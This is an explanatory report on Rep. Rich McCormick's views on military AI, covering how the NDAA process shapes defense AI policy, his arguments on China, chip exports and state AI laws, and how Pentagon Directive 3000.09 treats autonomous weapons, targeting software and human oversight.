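# Rich McCormick on Military and Defense Uses of Artificial Intelligence

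## McCormick's role in Congress and how defense AI policy is made

Rich McCormick is a Republican member of the US House of Representatives from Georgia. He flew CH-53E heavy-lift helicopters in the Marine Corps, then trained as a doctor and served in the Navy's Medical Corps, where he became a commander. He served for more than 25 years in the two services, including in Afghanistan and the Persian Gulf. He practiced emergency medicine and entered Congress in January 2023. He is not Dave McCormick, the Republican senator from Pennsylvania, who also talks often about AI and defense.

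Rich McCormick's views on military AI matter mainly because he sits on the House Armed Services Committee. The committee oversees the Department of Defense (also called the Department of War since 2025) and writes the House version of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly law that sets defense policy. Congress makes much of its law on military AI through that bill.

### Committee posts and the 2026 election

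McCormick joined the House Armed Services Committee in 2023 and has sat on its subcommittee on cyber, information technologies and innovation in both of his terms. The office of the subcommittee's chair, Rep. Don Bacon of Nebraska, listed him seventh of its ten Republicans for 2025–26 in *Bacon Welcomes Members to Subcommittee on Cyber, Information Technologies, and Innovation*. In 2022, when it was called the Subcommittee on Cyber, Innovative Technologies, and Information Systems, the panel said its jurisdiction included Pentagon policy, programs and accounts for artificial intelligence, so its small group of members sees defense AI proposals first.

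He has held two other posts that bear on AI. In 2024 he served on the bipartisan House task force on AI, whose report that December included a chapter on national security. In February 2025 he became chairman of the Science Committee's subcommittee on investigations and oversight. Rep. Rich McCormick's office, in *Congressman McCormick Appointed Chairman of Oversight and Investigations Subcommittee* (2025), named three civilian agencies among the bodies he expected to work with: NASA, the National Science Foundation and the National Institute of Standards and Technology. As chairman he could choose hearing topics and witnesses, but the post gave him no authority over the Pentagon. He was still chairman in September 2026, when House Science Committee Republicans (2026) posted his opening statement for a hearing on biotechnology and biosecurity.

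McCormick will lose that chair in January 2027, because his party lost the House and the majority party holds every committee and subcommittee chair. He won re-election on November 3, 2026, as 95.5 WSB reported in *Georgia House races bring familiar faces and new winners to Congress* (2026). Democrats took at least 258 of the 435 House seats and a 56-seat majority in the Senate, according to the Associated Press story in ABC News' *Democrats clinch a historic House majority of at least 258 seats* (2026). The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Midterm Elections Augur Oversight Shift* (2026) puts the House count at 259. Adam Smith of Washington, who led the House Armed Services Committee from 2019 to 2023, will lead it again.

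Each party assigns its members to committees afresh at the start of a Congress, and the split of seats roughly follows the split of the House. *Organizational Meeting for the 119th Congress* (2026), a House Armed Services Committee transcript from January 2025, lists 30 Republicans and 27 Democrats, with McCormick 21st among the Republicans. The Republican side will almost certainly shrink, but several members ahead of him or beside him are leaving. Bacon did not run again, and the Arms Control Association counts Jeff Crank, another Republican on the cyber panel, among those who lost. McCormick could plausibly gain seniority even though his party would be weaker.

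How much the change hurts McCormick depends on what he proposes. In the House Armed Services Committee Democrats' *Smith Statement on HASC Democrats' Priorities for the 120th Congress* (2026), Smith put "vigorous oversight" of the Pentagon first, asked for more public testimony from senior officials, and proposed reviving a subcommittee on investigations. He did not mention AI, but he said bipartisan work on acquisition reform, meaning changes to how the Pentagon buys things, should continue. A minority member who proposes faster buying may therefore lose little influence, but one whose proposal most Democrats dislike will have a much harder time than in 2025 or 2026.

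### What one member can do

At a hearing, each member usually gets five minutes to question the witnesses and can send further questions for written reply. Questions have no binding force, but they can put an official's answers on the record. Hearings are also where members most often talk about a subject in their own words, so they are good evidence of what a member thinks.

A member's other tools are part of the NDAA process. Before the markup, the session where the committee amends the bill, a member can ask the chairman or the staff to write an idea into the draft. This is often the easiest route, and it may leave no public record of who asked. A member can also seek report language, which is an instruction in the report accompanying the bill, typically for the Pentagon to brief the committee on some subject by a certain date. Report language does not have the force of law, but officials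 tend to comply because the same committee will write next year's bill.

McCormick can also propose amendments. The committee adopts many of them en bloc, meaning that the leaders of both parties bundle agreed amendments into a package that the committee passes in a single vote, usually without debating each item. If the committee rejects a proposal, or the idea comes too late for the committee to consider, the member can offer it when the whole House takes up the bill. McCormick also votes on other members' amendments and on the bill itself.

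Some of these acts are better evidence of his opinions than others. The final NDAA combines a pay raise, shipbuilding and hundreds of other provisions, so a vote for it is almost no evidence of his view of any AI clause in it. Sponsoring an amendment is better evidence because it shows that he wanted that text. If the amendment passes in an en bloc package, that means only that nobody objected strongly enough to pull it out.

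### One imaginary amendment, from markup to law

A hypothetical example can show how defense AI policy is made. A member of the cyber subcommittee wants stricter testing of military AI, so the member drafts a paragraph that bars the use of software that recommends targets until the Pentagon has tested it on poor or misleading sensor data. The paragraph also requires the Pentagon to send Congress the results within 180 days.

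*FY27 NDAA Resources*, the House Armed Services Committee's page of documents for the fiscal 2027 bill, H.R. 8800, shows the stages. Seven subcommittees each wrote a draft of their part, called a print. The chairman issued a text for the whole bill, called the chairman's mark. The full committee then amended that text, the Rules Committee set the terms of debate, and the bill went to the House floor.

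The member first asks for the paragraph to go into the subcommittee print. The chairman may decline, perhaps because the Pentagon has told his staff that the tests would delay systems already on order. The member then offers it as an amendment at the full committee markup, where it can fail on a vote or on procedure. If it gives a task to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, for instance, it enters the Science Committee's jurisdiction, and the chairman can refuse to consider it unless that committee waives its claim. More often, staff offer to include the amendment in an en bloc package if the member softens it. "No software" becomes "no software first fielded after 2028," or the ban is replaced by a briefing requirement in the committee's report, which is not law.

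Suppose the imaginary paragraph survives the committee's markup with the later date. In 2026 the committee finished its markup late on June 4, after debates on the Iran war and other charged subjects, as Roll Call reported in *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026). The Rules Committee then decides which further amendments the House may vote on. Members file far more than the House has time for, and most never reach a vote. By custom the majority party holds nine of the Rules Committee's 13 seats, so from January 2027 Democrats will decide which of McCormick's floor amendments the House may consider. The floor is mainly a danger for the imaginary paragraph, because another member could move to strike it.

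The Senate writes its own bill, which for fiscal 2027 is S. 4784. Leaders of the two armed services committees then negotiate a single text, mostly in private and often without a formal conference. If a provision appears in only one of the two bills, the negotiators may keep it, drop it, let the secretary of defense waive it, or replace it with a sentence in the explanatory statement that accompanies the final text. Both chambers vote on the compromise as a whole, and the president signs or vetoes it. At the January 2025 meeting of the House Armed Services Committee, Smith said Congress had finished the bill 64 years in a row. Members try to attach their ideas to the bill in large part because of that record.

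Even a provision that is signed into law may have little effect. The NDAA authorizes spending, but a separate appropriations bill provides the money. The Senate's version for fiscal 2027 would provide nearly $1.1 trillion to the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies, according to *Defense, 2027*, a summary by Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans. If that bill doesn't fund the new tests, the Pentagon will be legally required to carry them out without extra staff. Officials also decide, at least at first, which programs count as "software that recommends targets."

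### Four terms

An autonomous weapon system can, once activated, select and engage targets without further action by a human operator. A drone that circles over an area, detects an enemy radar and dives into it on its own fits the definition, but one that a pilot steers onto the radar by video does not, however advanced its electronics. Pentagon rules permit autonomous weapons under certain conditions.

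Decision support is software that sorts information or proposes options while a person makes the decision. For example, a program might scan drone footage, mark twelve trucks as probable missile launchers and rank them by urgency, and an officer would then choose which to strike. If the machine made the final selection instead, the system would not be decision support, even if it used the same image-recognition model.

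The kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result. For example, a satellite spots a launcher, an analyst confirms what it is, a commander approves the strike, an aircraft drops the bomb, and a drone films the site afterward. AI can speed up any of these steps. An autonomous weapon carries out several of them itself, including choosing the target.

Human oversight means a person's ability to understand, approve, stop or answer for what a military AI system does. The officer with the twelve trucks has real oversight if she can see why the software flagged each one, has time to check, and can call off the strike. If she has four seconds per truck and sees only a score, she has little oversight, even though a human still makes each decision. So a system can count as decision support and still raise many of the worries people have about autonomous weapons.

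### The Pentagon's AI in 2026

The Pentagon set up the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) in 2022 to lead its work on data and AI. The office's chief, Cameron Stanley, testified to McCormick's subcommittee on May 14, 2026. In his *Written Statement for the Record*, Stanley (2026) described AI that the military already uses at scale in Operation Epic Fury, the US military campaign against Iran.

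The main tool is the Maven Smart System. It grew out of Project Maven, which began in 2017, when analysts were spending sixteen-hour days watching drone video for small signs of a threat. Engineers thought computer-vision models could flag the moments worth reviewing. The models worked, but analysts still had to move between eight disconnected screens, so the team placed engineers alongside military users and rebuilt the software around how those users worked. Maven now gives more than 50,000 users a shared display, from front-line operators up to the president. A companion system, the War Data Platform, supplies the data. Stanley credited the two systems with enabling US forces to strike more than 13,000 targets within weeks.

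Most military users work with more ordinary forms of AI. GenAI.mil, the department's platform for the leading commercial models, had passed 1.2 million users by May. Staff had used it to deploy more than 60,000 AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with some independence. Some agents search federal law, and others give guidance on the law of armed conflict. The platform had trained just over 30,000 people, or about one for every forty users. Stanley's stated aim is to extend AI to the department's more than three million people.

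Other projects are more directly tied to combat. Swarm Forge is developing what Stanley called a "semi-autonomous" swarm, and Ender's Foundry is a simulator for working out tactics and how people and machines should share tasks. Both are among seven fast-moving projects under the AI Acceleration Strategy, which the department released on January 12, 2026. The CDAO has also cut the time to award some contracts from years to as little as 45 days. It plans a network of computing sites, from centers of 100 megawatts or more on federal land to portable units that can run in the field without a connection.

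All of this is an agency's account of its own success, given to legislators whose support it wanted. Stanley offered no error rates for Maven and no comparison with what US forces would have struck without it. He wrote of tools that "amplify human judgment," but did not explain who approves a target the software proposes, or what a semi-autonomous swarm may do before a person gives approval.

His figures for speed also don't specify which steps they cover. He says in one passage that the systems compress targeting timelines "from days into seconds" and in another that they cut the time to synchronize targeting in the Middle East from weeks to hours. The two figures may measure different parts of the kill chain. An officer has almost no time to check the target if the seconds include her approval, but she may have more time than her predecessors did in Iraq and Afghanistan if they cover only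 gathering and matching data.

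## His case for moving fast: competition with China

McCormick made his fullest public case for moving fast on AI in a talk on November 3, 2025. An article in National Defense magazine that month quoted the same talk. In the transcript, Hudson Institute's *Congressman Rich McCormick on Securing American AI Leadership* (2025), he argued that AI will help decide which country leads the world in military and economic power, and that China is close enough to take the lead from the United States. He believes America's advantage is that hundreds or even thousands of private companies compete to build AI, and that heavy regulation or government favoritism toward particular companies would waste it. He concluded that rules should be light and that American firms should sell basic chips around the world, while the country protects the technology that matters most for weapons and cybersecurity.

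Most of the talk was about the civilian economy. He spoke about taxes, nuclear power, health care and shipbuilding, but not about autonomous weapons or software that picks targets, so applying his argument to the Pentagon's AI means extending it.

### How close China is

Few people in defense policy dispute that AI will affect military power, but they disagree about how. The House Armed Services Committee's *Man and Machine* (2024) is the transcript of a July 2023 hearing held by McCormick's subcommittee. Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, said there that AI's impact would be similar to that of nuclear weapons. Klon Kitchen of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, expected a more mundane effect in the near term, with AI improving an enemy's logistics. Craig Martell, a former head of the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office,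 has warned against treating AI as a single, decisive technology.

A lead in commercial AI also doesn't automatically become a military lead. Wang said companies had trained the consumer models of 2023 on essentially no military data, so those models would do poorly on military problems. His point is weaker now that GenAI.mil is in wide use, but someone still has to adapt a general model to a military task.

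McCormick's evidence that China is close consists mostly of numbers without sources. He told the Hudson audience that China has 47 percent of the world's AI developers and about half of its AI patents. He also said China had invested about $38 billion in technology the year before, and that America was "nowhere close." The spending comparison makes sense only for government money, because American companies spend far more than $38 billion on AI every year. Patent counts are weak evidence too, since a country can have many patents that nobody uses.

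But the United States has more computing power than China. In a December letter, the House Select Committee on China (2025) cited Epoch AI research which found that the United States hosts most of the performance of the world's GPU clusters, the banks of chips that train and run AI, with China second. China is a stronger rival in low-cost models. Two senior House Republicans urged President Trump to back low-cost American models because of China's growing dominance, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*. McCormick is right that China is a serious competitor, but his figures don't show that America is about to lose.

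### Private money and military money

McCormick had made an earlier version of his argument about private competition at the 2023 hearing. Wang had testified that China's government was on track to spend about three times as much on AI as the US government. McCormick replied that America had private investors and that China could not match them "because they don't have a private industry." He asked how the two countries compared in combined government and private spending. He said the American approach could outpace China's "as long as we put the right guardrails on it."

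Wang agreed that private investment in the United States was enormous, but he said the country shouldn't "rest easy" on it, because military uses needed their own investment. He estimated that China's military was spending 1 to 2 percent of its budget on AI, and the Pentagon 0.1 to 0.2 percent. McCormick called that a good point and said he was glad to see private firms working with the Pentagon.

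He was wrong that China has no private industry. Later in the hearing, Wang mentioned reports that ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, and other Chinese firms had bought billions of dollars' worth of AI chips that year. McCormick may have meant that the Communist Party can tell such companies what to do, which is a fairer point. But state direction sometimes works. Wang said Americans invented the original techniques of computer vision, and China then used government money to build a facial recognition industry and came to dominate the field's international rankings.

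Wang's spending figures are out of date. They were estimates from an executive whose company sold AI services to the Pentagon, and they predate both GenAI.mil and the AI Acceleration Strategy. They are also hard to update, because AI money is scattered across many programs and China publishes little detail about its military budget. The opening summary of the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* lists drones, munitions and shipbuilding among the priorities but gives no total for AI. At Wang's rate, the trillion-dollar bill would contain only $1 billion to $2 billion for AI, though the true figure is probably much higher.

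McCormick didn't explain what he meant by "the right guardrails". He had just told Kitchen that he worried about Chinese students taking American technology home, so he may have meant barriers against leaks rather than safety rules.

### Civilian rules and military tests

At Hudson, McCormick's evidence against regulation came mostly from outside AI. He said Europe had regulated itself "into oblivion" and that repaving less than a mile of road in his district had cost $750,000 and brought an 18-month delay. But Europe's slow growth has several causes, including the shrinking population that McCormick himself mentioned, and its technology industry is not weak everywhere. Jakob Hensing, a German researcher in the audience, pointed out that the world relies on European machines, chiefly from ASML, to make chips. McCormick answered that relying on friendly countries is fine.

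In 2023, Kitchen made a similar complaint about Europe that applies more directly to defense. He said allied forces can share systems only if their countries' technology rules are compatible, and he thought the European Union was moving away from compatibility by holding back American technology to build up its own.

Most of McCormick's argument doesn't cover the testing of military AI, and he did not say at Hudson that it does. A company that sells software in fifty states may face fifty sets of rules, but the Pentagon is a single buyer that sets its own requirements, so its tests are more like a customer inspecting the goods. Commercial customers can also drop a bad product, while competition corrects mistakes slowly in war. If a targeting program fails, the soldiers or civilians it may harm can't switch to another supplier.

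The witnesses in 2023 all wanted the Pentagon to adopt AI quickly, but none asked it to skip testing. Wang wanted test and evaluation to be a standard part of buying AI, though his company stood to gain because it was building a platform for evaluating models. Haniyeh Mahmoudian, an AI ethicist at the software company DataRobot, said that standard procedures could make evaluation much faster. Kitchen, the most impatient of them, said that guardrails "really do" matter, but that the military should not have to perfect them before it begins.

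Some of McCormick's argument does apply, because slow testing is a disadvantage if a rival fields its weapon first. At the subcommittee's first hearing of 2023, Christian Brose of the weapons company Anduril said the United States had been too slow to respond to new military technology, largely because of its own politics and bureaucracy. Rep. Seth Moulton, a Democrat, gave much the same warning, according to the House Armed Services Committee's *The Future of War* (2023).

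McCormick objected to the road delay because everyone knew the work would go ahead. A military test wastes time in the same way if it could never change the decision to field a system, but a test that might reveal that the software mistakes ambulances for missile launchers is worth waiting for. Congress seems to think it can have both speed and checks. *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (Kraus, 2026) found support for both AI adoption and AI safety in the fiscal 2026 law.

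### The diffusion rule and the credit for ending it

McCormick has done more on chip exports than on any other part of this argument. In January 2025 the departing Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule. McCormick calls it the "AI Diffusion Act," but it was a regulation written by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, so the next administration could drop it without new legislation. The rule required a license to export chips above a certain performance level anywhere in the world, and it sorted countries into three tiers. More than 150 countries, including some NATO allies, were in the second tier and faced caps on the chips they could buy.

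On April 30, 2025, McCormick and Rep. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to withdraw the rule or change its structure. In their letter (Office of Rep. McCormick, 2025), they accepted the aim of stopping chips from reaching China through other countries. But they argued that countries unable to buy enough American chips would turn to Chinese ones, as they believed had happened with 5G phone networks, and that American chipmakers would then lose the revenue that pays for their next generation of chips.

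McCormick has claimed much of the credit for the end of the rule. In *Don't let AI slip away*, a Washington Examiner op-ed of May 12, 2025, he wrote that he had "led the charge" against the rule and that it had fallen the week before. At Hudson he said "it was my letter to Lutnick that made all the difference," not the influence of Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, though moments later he called it a group effort.

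The dates fit the group effort better. On March 20, TechNet, an association of technology companies, asked for a review in its *Letter to Secretary Lutnick on AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). Senators Pete Ricketts and Roger Wicker pressed for withdrawal in early April, according to the Office of Senator Roger Wicker's *Wicker, Colleagues Send Letter Calling for Reform to Biden AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). McCormick's letter may have helped, but it arrived late in the campaign.

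### Which chips count as basic

In the op-ed, McCormick wrote that export controls are "an essential tool" if the government applies them precisely. His Economic Espionage Prevention Act, which passed the House in 2025, would authorize sanctions on foreign entities that violate them.

He has been much vaguer about which products he would control. He called the chips he would sell "basic" but gave no performance level. At Hudson he said the country must protect its best cyber and weapons technology "even against maybe some of our closest allies," though he wanted information to flow freely to a few, such as Japan, Britain and Australia. He also favored giving Taiwan advanced military technology, despite fears that China would get hold of it, to help protect the factories that make most of the world's advanced chips.

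The host, Jason Hsu, a former legislator in Taiwan, asked whether America should get China hooked on its technology or keep a firewall. McCormick went back to the diffusion rule, though his letter against it had been about sales to countries other than China. He added that China would become dominant if it didn't rely on American technology at all. That sounds like support for selling China at least some chips.

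The only other clue is McCormick's January 2026 vote against the AI OVERWATCH Act in the House Foreign Affairs Committee, which approved the bill 42 to 2, with one member voting present. The bill would require licenses for certain chip exports and let Congress block them. It also included a two-year ban on selling Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China, according to Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* (2026). Andy Barr of Kentucky cast the other no vote, and neither he nor McCormick spoke at the meeting to explain why, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026).

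Blackwell chips were not basic in the ordinary sense. But the vote doesn't prove that McCormick would sell them to China. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, opposed the bill because he thought it tied the president's hands, and Rep. Darrell Issa objected that Congress is "not a good regulator." McCormick may have agreed with either of them.

### Senator Banks's proposal

At Hudson, McCormick also criticized a friend, Senator Jim Banks of Indiana, for "doing basically the Diffusion Act 2.0." He didn't name the bill, but he almost certainly meant the GAIN AI Act, Banks's chip proposal, which Congress was considering that autumn. The act would have required chipmakers to serve American customers before foreign buyers in general, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips not expected to make it* (2025), or before buyers in China and other adversaries,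 according to the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026).

McCormick's comparison is fairer if the act covered every foreign buyer, but even then it is inexact. The diffusion rule capped what whole countries could buy, while GAIN AI would have set the order in which chipmakers served buyers, so a chipmaker with enough stock could have supplied them all.

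The Senate included GAIN AI in its version of the fiscal 2026 NDAA, but the House version left it out. Microsoft supported the proposal and Nvidia opposed it. MeriTalk reported that it did not make the final text. Trump signed the bill on December 18, 2025, according to *FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (Wilson, 2025).

Banks's office says the core principles of GAIN AI went into the Commerce Department's January 2026 rule on exports of Nvidia's H200 chip. In July 2026 he also got his own AI OVERWATCH Act into the Senate's fiscal 2027 NDAA. The act would keep the most advanced chips from countries of concern for another 18 months. Before approving sales of weaker chips, the Commerce Department would have to certify that the sales would not reduce American supply.

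By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the 2027 defense authorization bill (Cooper and Burke 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). The fight over chips continued into November, when Tiahrt (2026) urged Congress not to harm the chip industry in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*. But by then many Republicans were moving toward tighter export controls after a spying scandal involving Nvidia, according to Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls*. McCormick was already in a small minority in January, and his side has probably shrunk since.

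### The case for tighter controls

Supporters of export controls have a good reply to the claim that China would fill any gap America leaves. Their main example is the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia makes for the Chinese market. In July 2025 the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2025) told Lutnick that Nvidia could produce the H20 at a scale no Chinese competitor could match. The committee's *Moolenaar Warns Against Undermining US AI Advantage in Nvidia-China Review* (2025) adds that the H20 significantly outperformed anything Chinese firms were mass-producing, and that such chips were instrumental in building the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 model. If that is right, a ban would leave Chinese developers short of computing power, at least for some years.

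The panel's December letter also undercuts the distinction between basic and advanced chips. The panel argued that total computing power, not the efficiency of each chip, drives progress in AI. On that view, China could make up for weaker chips by buying enough of them.

A cheap chip can also end up inside a weapon. Talking Points Memo cites a New York Times report that Russia tested drones in Ukraine in 2026 that ran on Nvidia's Jetson Orin, a small computer module. According to Ukrainian investigators, the module made the decision to strike without a human pilot confirming the target, and the drones killed three people in Zaporizhzhia in July. The case weakens McCormick's distinction, because a basic product became the part of the weapon that selected targets. It also complicates his opponents' position, because US law already barred exports to Russia for military use and Nvidia said the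 modules were available on resale markets.

Huang argues that Chinese chips can now do much of what Nvidia's do, so a ban would only give up the market. If he is right, the committee's 2025 claims are becoming less convincing. McCormick's argument seems strongest for friendly countries that would otherwise buy Chinese equipment, and weakest for sales to China itself, where the buyer may be the rival he wants to outpace.

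### State AI laws

McCormick also wants to stop states from regulating AI. In May 2025 he defended a House proposal to bar them for ten years from enforcing their own AI laws. He said in Route Fifty's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regs aims to level the playing field* that companies selling across state lines would otherwise end up in "regulatory purgatory," and that small firms would suffer most. He expected the country to settle on national guardrails later. More than 140 consumer protection groups objected that states were already acting against real harms, such as discrimination by algorithms.

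The Senate removed the proposal by 99 votes to 1. McCormick answered "100%" when asked that July whether he would keep pushing for it, Route Fifty reported in *Congress’ AI moratorium isn’t dead yet, Rep. McCormick says*.

His position conflicts with his remarks at Hudson, where he praised a country in which fifty states do things "50 different ways" and copy whatever works best. He said this was an advantage whether the subject was "AI or energy." Seventeen Republican governors had used nearly the same reasoning against the moratorium. McCormick could answer that software crosses state borders in a way that schools or roads do not, but he didn't try to reconcile the two views.

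In late 2025, Senator Ted Cruz and House Majority Leader Steve Scalise circulated language to override state AI laws, and Republicans considered adding it to the fiscal 2026 NDAA. Trump argued that China would "easily catch us" without a single federal standard (The Washington Stand, *AI Regulation Moratorium Fails to Pass Senate NDAA*, 2025). Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, said the idea lacked support (Adams, *Congress Could Slip a Major AI Regulation Change Into the NDAA*, 2025). Party leaders confirmed in early December that they would leave the language out of the bill (PYMNTS, *State AI Moratorium Dropped From Defense Authorization Bill*, 2025). The override would have changed little about how the Pentagon tests or uses AI, because state legislatures don't set those rules.

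## Autonomy, decision support and human oversight

McCormick made his most direct statement about AI in combat at a hearing of his subcommittee on March 22, 2024, while questioning Craig Martell, then head of the CDAO. The transcript, the House Armed Services Committee's *The Technology and AI Fight for 21st-Century Operations* (2025), shows that McCormick's concern about the kill chain was China rather than machines deciding whom to kill.

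### The exchange with Martell

McCormick began by mentioning the first meeting of the House AI task force, which had just taken place. He said AI was advancing exponentially and asked what that pace meant for a Pentagon trying to use the technology while lawmakers tried to keep up.

Martell replied that he was bullish on AI but doubted that the science supported the marketing. He thought it was a mistake to treat AI as one thing that wins the war for whoever has it. He said the Pentagon should judge it one use at a time, with good data and measurements that show whether it is working. He said some uses did work, such as retrieving information and writing first drafts, but he called the idea that AI would do people's reasoning for them "way-overhyped."

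McCormick countered that one side could have AI while the other went without, because China was talking about taking over an island that makes nearly all of America's AI chips, and America had no backup. Martell agreed that chips were a national security issue and said he had meant only the models. He then described a scale his office was building to grade AI models, based on the five levels used for self-driving cars. He said some people had claimed level 5 for their cars when the cars were really at level 3.

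The mention of cars prompted McCormick's best-known words on the subject. As an emergency doctor, he said, he was all for young people not driving, if someone could work out how to do it safely. He then turned to the military, saying, "I am very concerned about the kill chain." He said he was thinking of "disruptive Chinese technologies" that compete with America in cybersecurity, and that this worried him most.

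In context, McCormick's sentence about the kill chain seems to have meant that China could break into the systems American forces use to find and strike targets, or build faster ones. His mention of cybersecurity and his later pilot program to protect the Army's AI systems favor the first reading. He was not objecting to a machine making the decision to fire under either reading, although the sentence could pass for a warning about autonomous weapons when read alone.

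The remark about cars suggests that he would let a machine replace a person if the machine were safer, but he didn't say whether he would apply the same standard to weapons.

Rep. Pat Fallon, a Texas Republican, raised autonomous weapons a few minutes later. He said the United States lost a thousand fighter aircraft in a very short time in some war games, and he wanted more autonomous aircraft to avoid such losses. Martell agreed. McCormick's time was over by then, and his two written follow-up questions were about merging the Pentagon's public websites. He may have said more in the classified session that followed.

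The task force's December 2024 report recommended that Congress continue to oversee the Pentagon's policies on autonomous weapons and support international cooperation on military AI. McCormick was one of 24 members, so the report is better evidence of what they could all accept than of his own preferences.

### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012. The current public debate is about the January 2023 version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Its central requirement is that designers let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force."

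The word "appropriate" is open to broad interpretation. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a "human in the loop," a phrase that never appears in Pentagon policy, according to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, which predates the 2023 version. A commander might exercise judgment by approving each shot, or by deciding where and when to switch the weapon on. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticized the Pentagon for keeping the ambiguous wording. CNAS (2023), a think tank, noted that this wording had been central to the American position in United Nations talks, so changing it would have been a major step.

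Testers must also check that a weapon works against an enemy who adapts to it. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get input from an operator. Operators must be able to understand the weapon's controls and see what it is doing.

Most new autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials, once before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The research chief joins them for the first review and the acquisition chief for the second. They consider the risks to people and things that are not targets, and they need a legal review before they approve. The deputy secretary of defense can waive these requirements for urgent military need. Legislative text collected by the Emerging Technology Observatory would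 require the Pentagon to tell Congress about any waiver within 30 days.

The directive's rules described here date from 2023 and may have changed since. On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the September 3 deadline.

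It was also unclear whether the new version would be looser. DefenseScoop reported that Trump's memorandum reversed several of the Biden administration's oversight requirements. But Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, saw the memorandum and an executive order from the same week as signs of a more careful approach.

Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and fellow Marine veteran, feared the Pentagon was rushing. He wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He added that an enemy might manipulate a hastily fielded weapon to cause such an incident, because the host country might then restrict American use of its bases.

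Gallego, much like McCormick, fears that an enemy will interfere with American systems, and concludes that careful review is part of the defense. McCormick could accept this argument without taking back anything he said to Martell. He could also argue that a long review leaves American forces with older systems that are easier to attack.

### Missile defense

Suppose twenty missiles are a minute away from a destroyer. A sailor can't approve every interceptor in time, so the crew lets the ship's defenses pick out the missiles and fire at them. Those defenses are an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition.

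The Department of Defense nonetheless exempts such a system from the senior review if it protects a crewed ship or an occupied base, fires only at equipment, and has an operator who can stop it. A system that could also target the people operating the enemy's launchers isn't exempt. Even an exempt system must go through testing.

The directive requires only that the operator be able to stop the system "before unacceptable levels of damage occur," which may be after the first shots. She might have time to notice that the system is firing at the wrong kind of object, but not to check each target.

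McCormick would probably accept this use. If his main worry is a Chinese attack on the kill chain, requiring a person to approve each defensive shot would make that attack easier. This is a fairly safe inference from his priorities. It is unclear from his words how long the crew may leave the system on, or what it should do when civilian aircraft are nearby.

### Software that ranks targets

The directive gives little protection in the case of the officer with twelve probable missile launchers on her screen. If the software is part of a weapon, the weapon counts as semi-autonomous as long as she controls which targets it attacks. The Pentagon must still test it and give her a clear interface, but the directive does not require senior review.

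The directive covers only weapon systems, so it doesn't apply to software that is separate from any weapon. This probably excludes planning tools such as Maven. Even for software that is part of a weapon, the directive sets no minimum time for checking a target.

The House Armed Services Committee's fiscal 2027 defense bill would close much of the gap, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* explains. The bill would require the Pentagon to write guidelines for AI that would "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about using force. The provision came from McCormick's subcommittee, though that doesn't show he asked for it.

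Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute told the magazine that this would be a big change. He said planners in the Iran war had AI help choose targets and weapons, as well as asking it how to destroy a given target. A traditional planning staff has many experts who check one another, but it is almost impossible to see how the software reached its answer. Bill Bender, a retired Air Force general, also wanted oversight but warned that Congress would need to loosen the limits promptly as the technology improved.

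Martell had raised a related problem at the 2024 hearing, where he told Rep. Matt Gaetz, a Florida Republican, that generative AI is most useful when it helps experts and dangerous when it lets novices replace them, because its output is hard to check. He told Fallon that a model trained before a war will get worse as the fighting changes the conditions it was trained on. He said the habit was to ship models and "continue to believe," but the military needed to keep measuring them after delivery.

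These are strong reasons to test the officer and the software together, under time pressure and with some wrong targets on the list. McCormick did not object when Martell told him to judge each use of AI separately, an approach that would point toward such tests. But he didn't endorse it either, and nothing he said in the exchange settles how much checking an officer should do before a strike.

### A drone that loses its link

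If an enemy jams the radio link to an armed drone, the drone must carry on, circle or go home. This is the hardest case for McCormick and the one closest to his stated worry.

The Department of Defense's 2023 directive has no explicit rule for a lost communications link. The earlier version, *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), said that a semi-autonomous drone that lost contact could not select and attack targets that an operator had not already chosen.

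The 2023 version reaches a similar result less directly. If the operator chose a particular tank before the jamming began, the drone may keep flying toward it, much as a homing missile does. If the drone can no longer complete the attack within the limits the commander set, it must stop or get new instructions, and it can't get instructions without a link. A drone designed to pick a new tank on its own has an autonomous mode, so it generally needs the senior review, even if an operator controls it the rest of the time.

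The directive also treats jamming and poor communications as possible causes of failure. Designers must reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still letting the drone do its job. The directive does not demand the lowest possible risk, since a weapon that never fired would meet that standard. The officials who approve the weapon therefore have to decide how many unintended attacks are acceptable.

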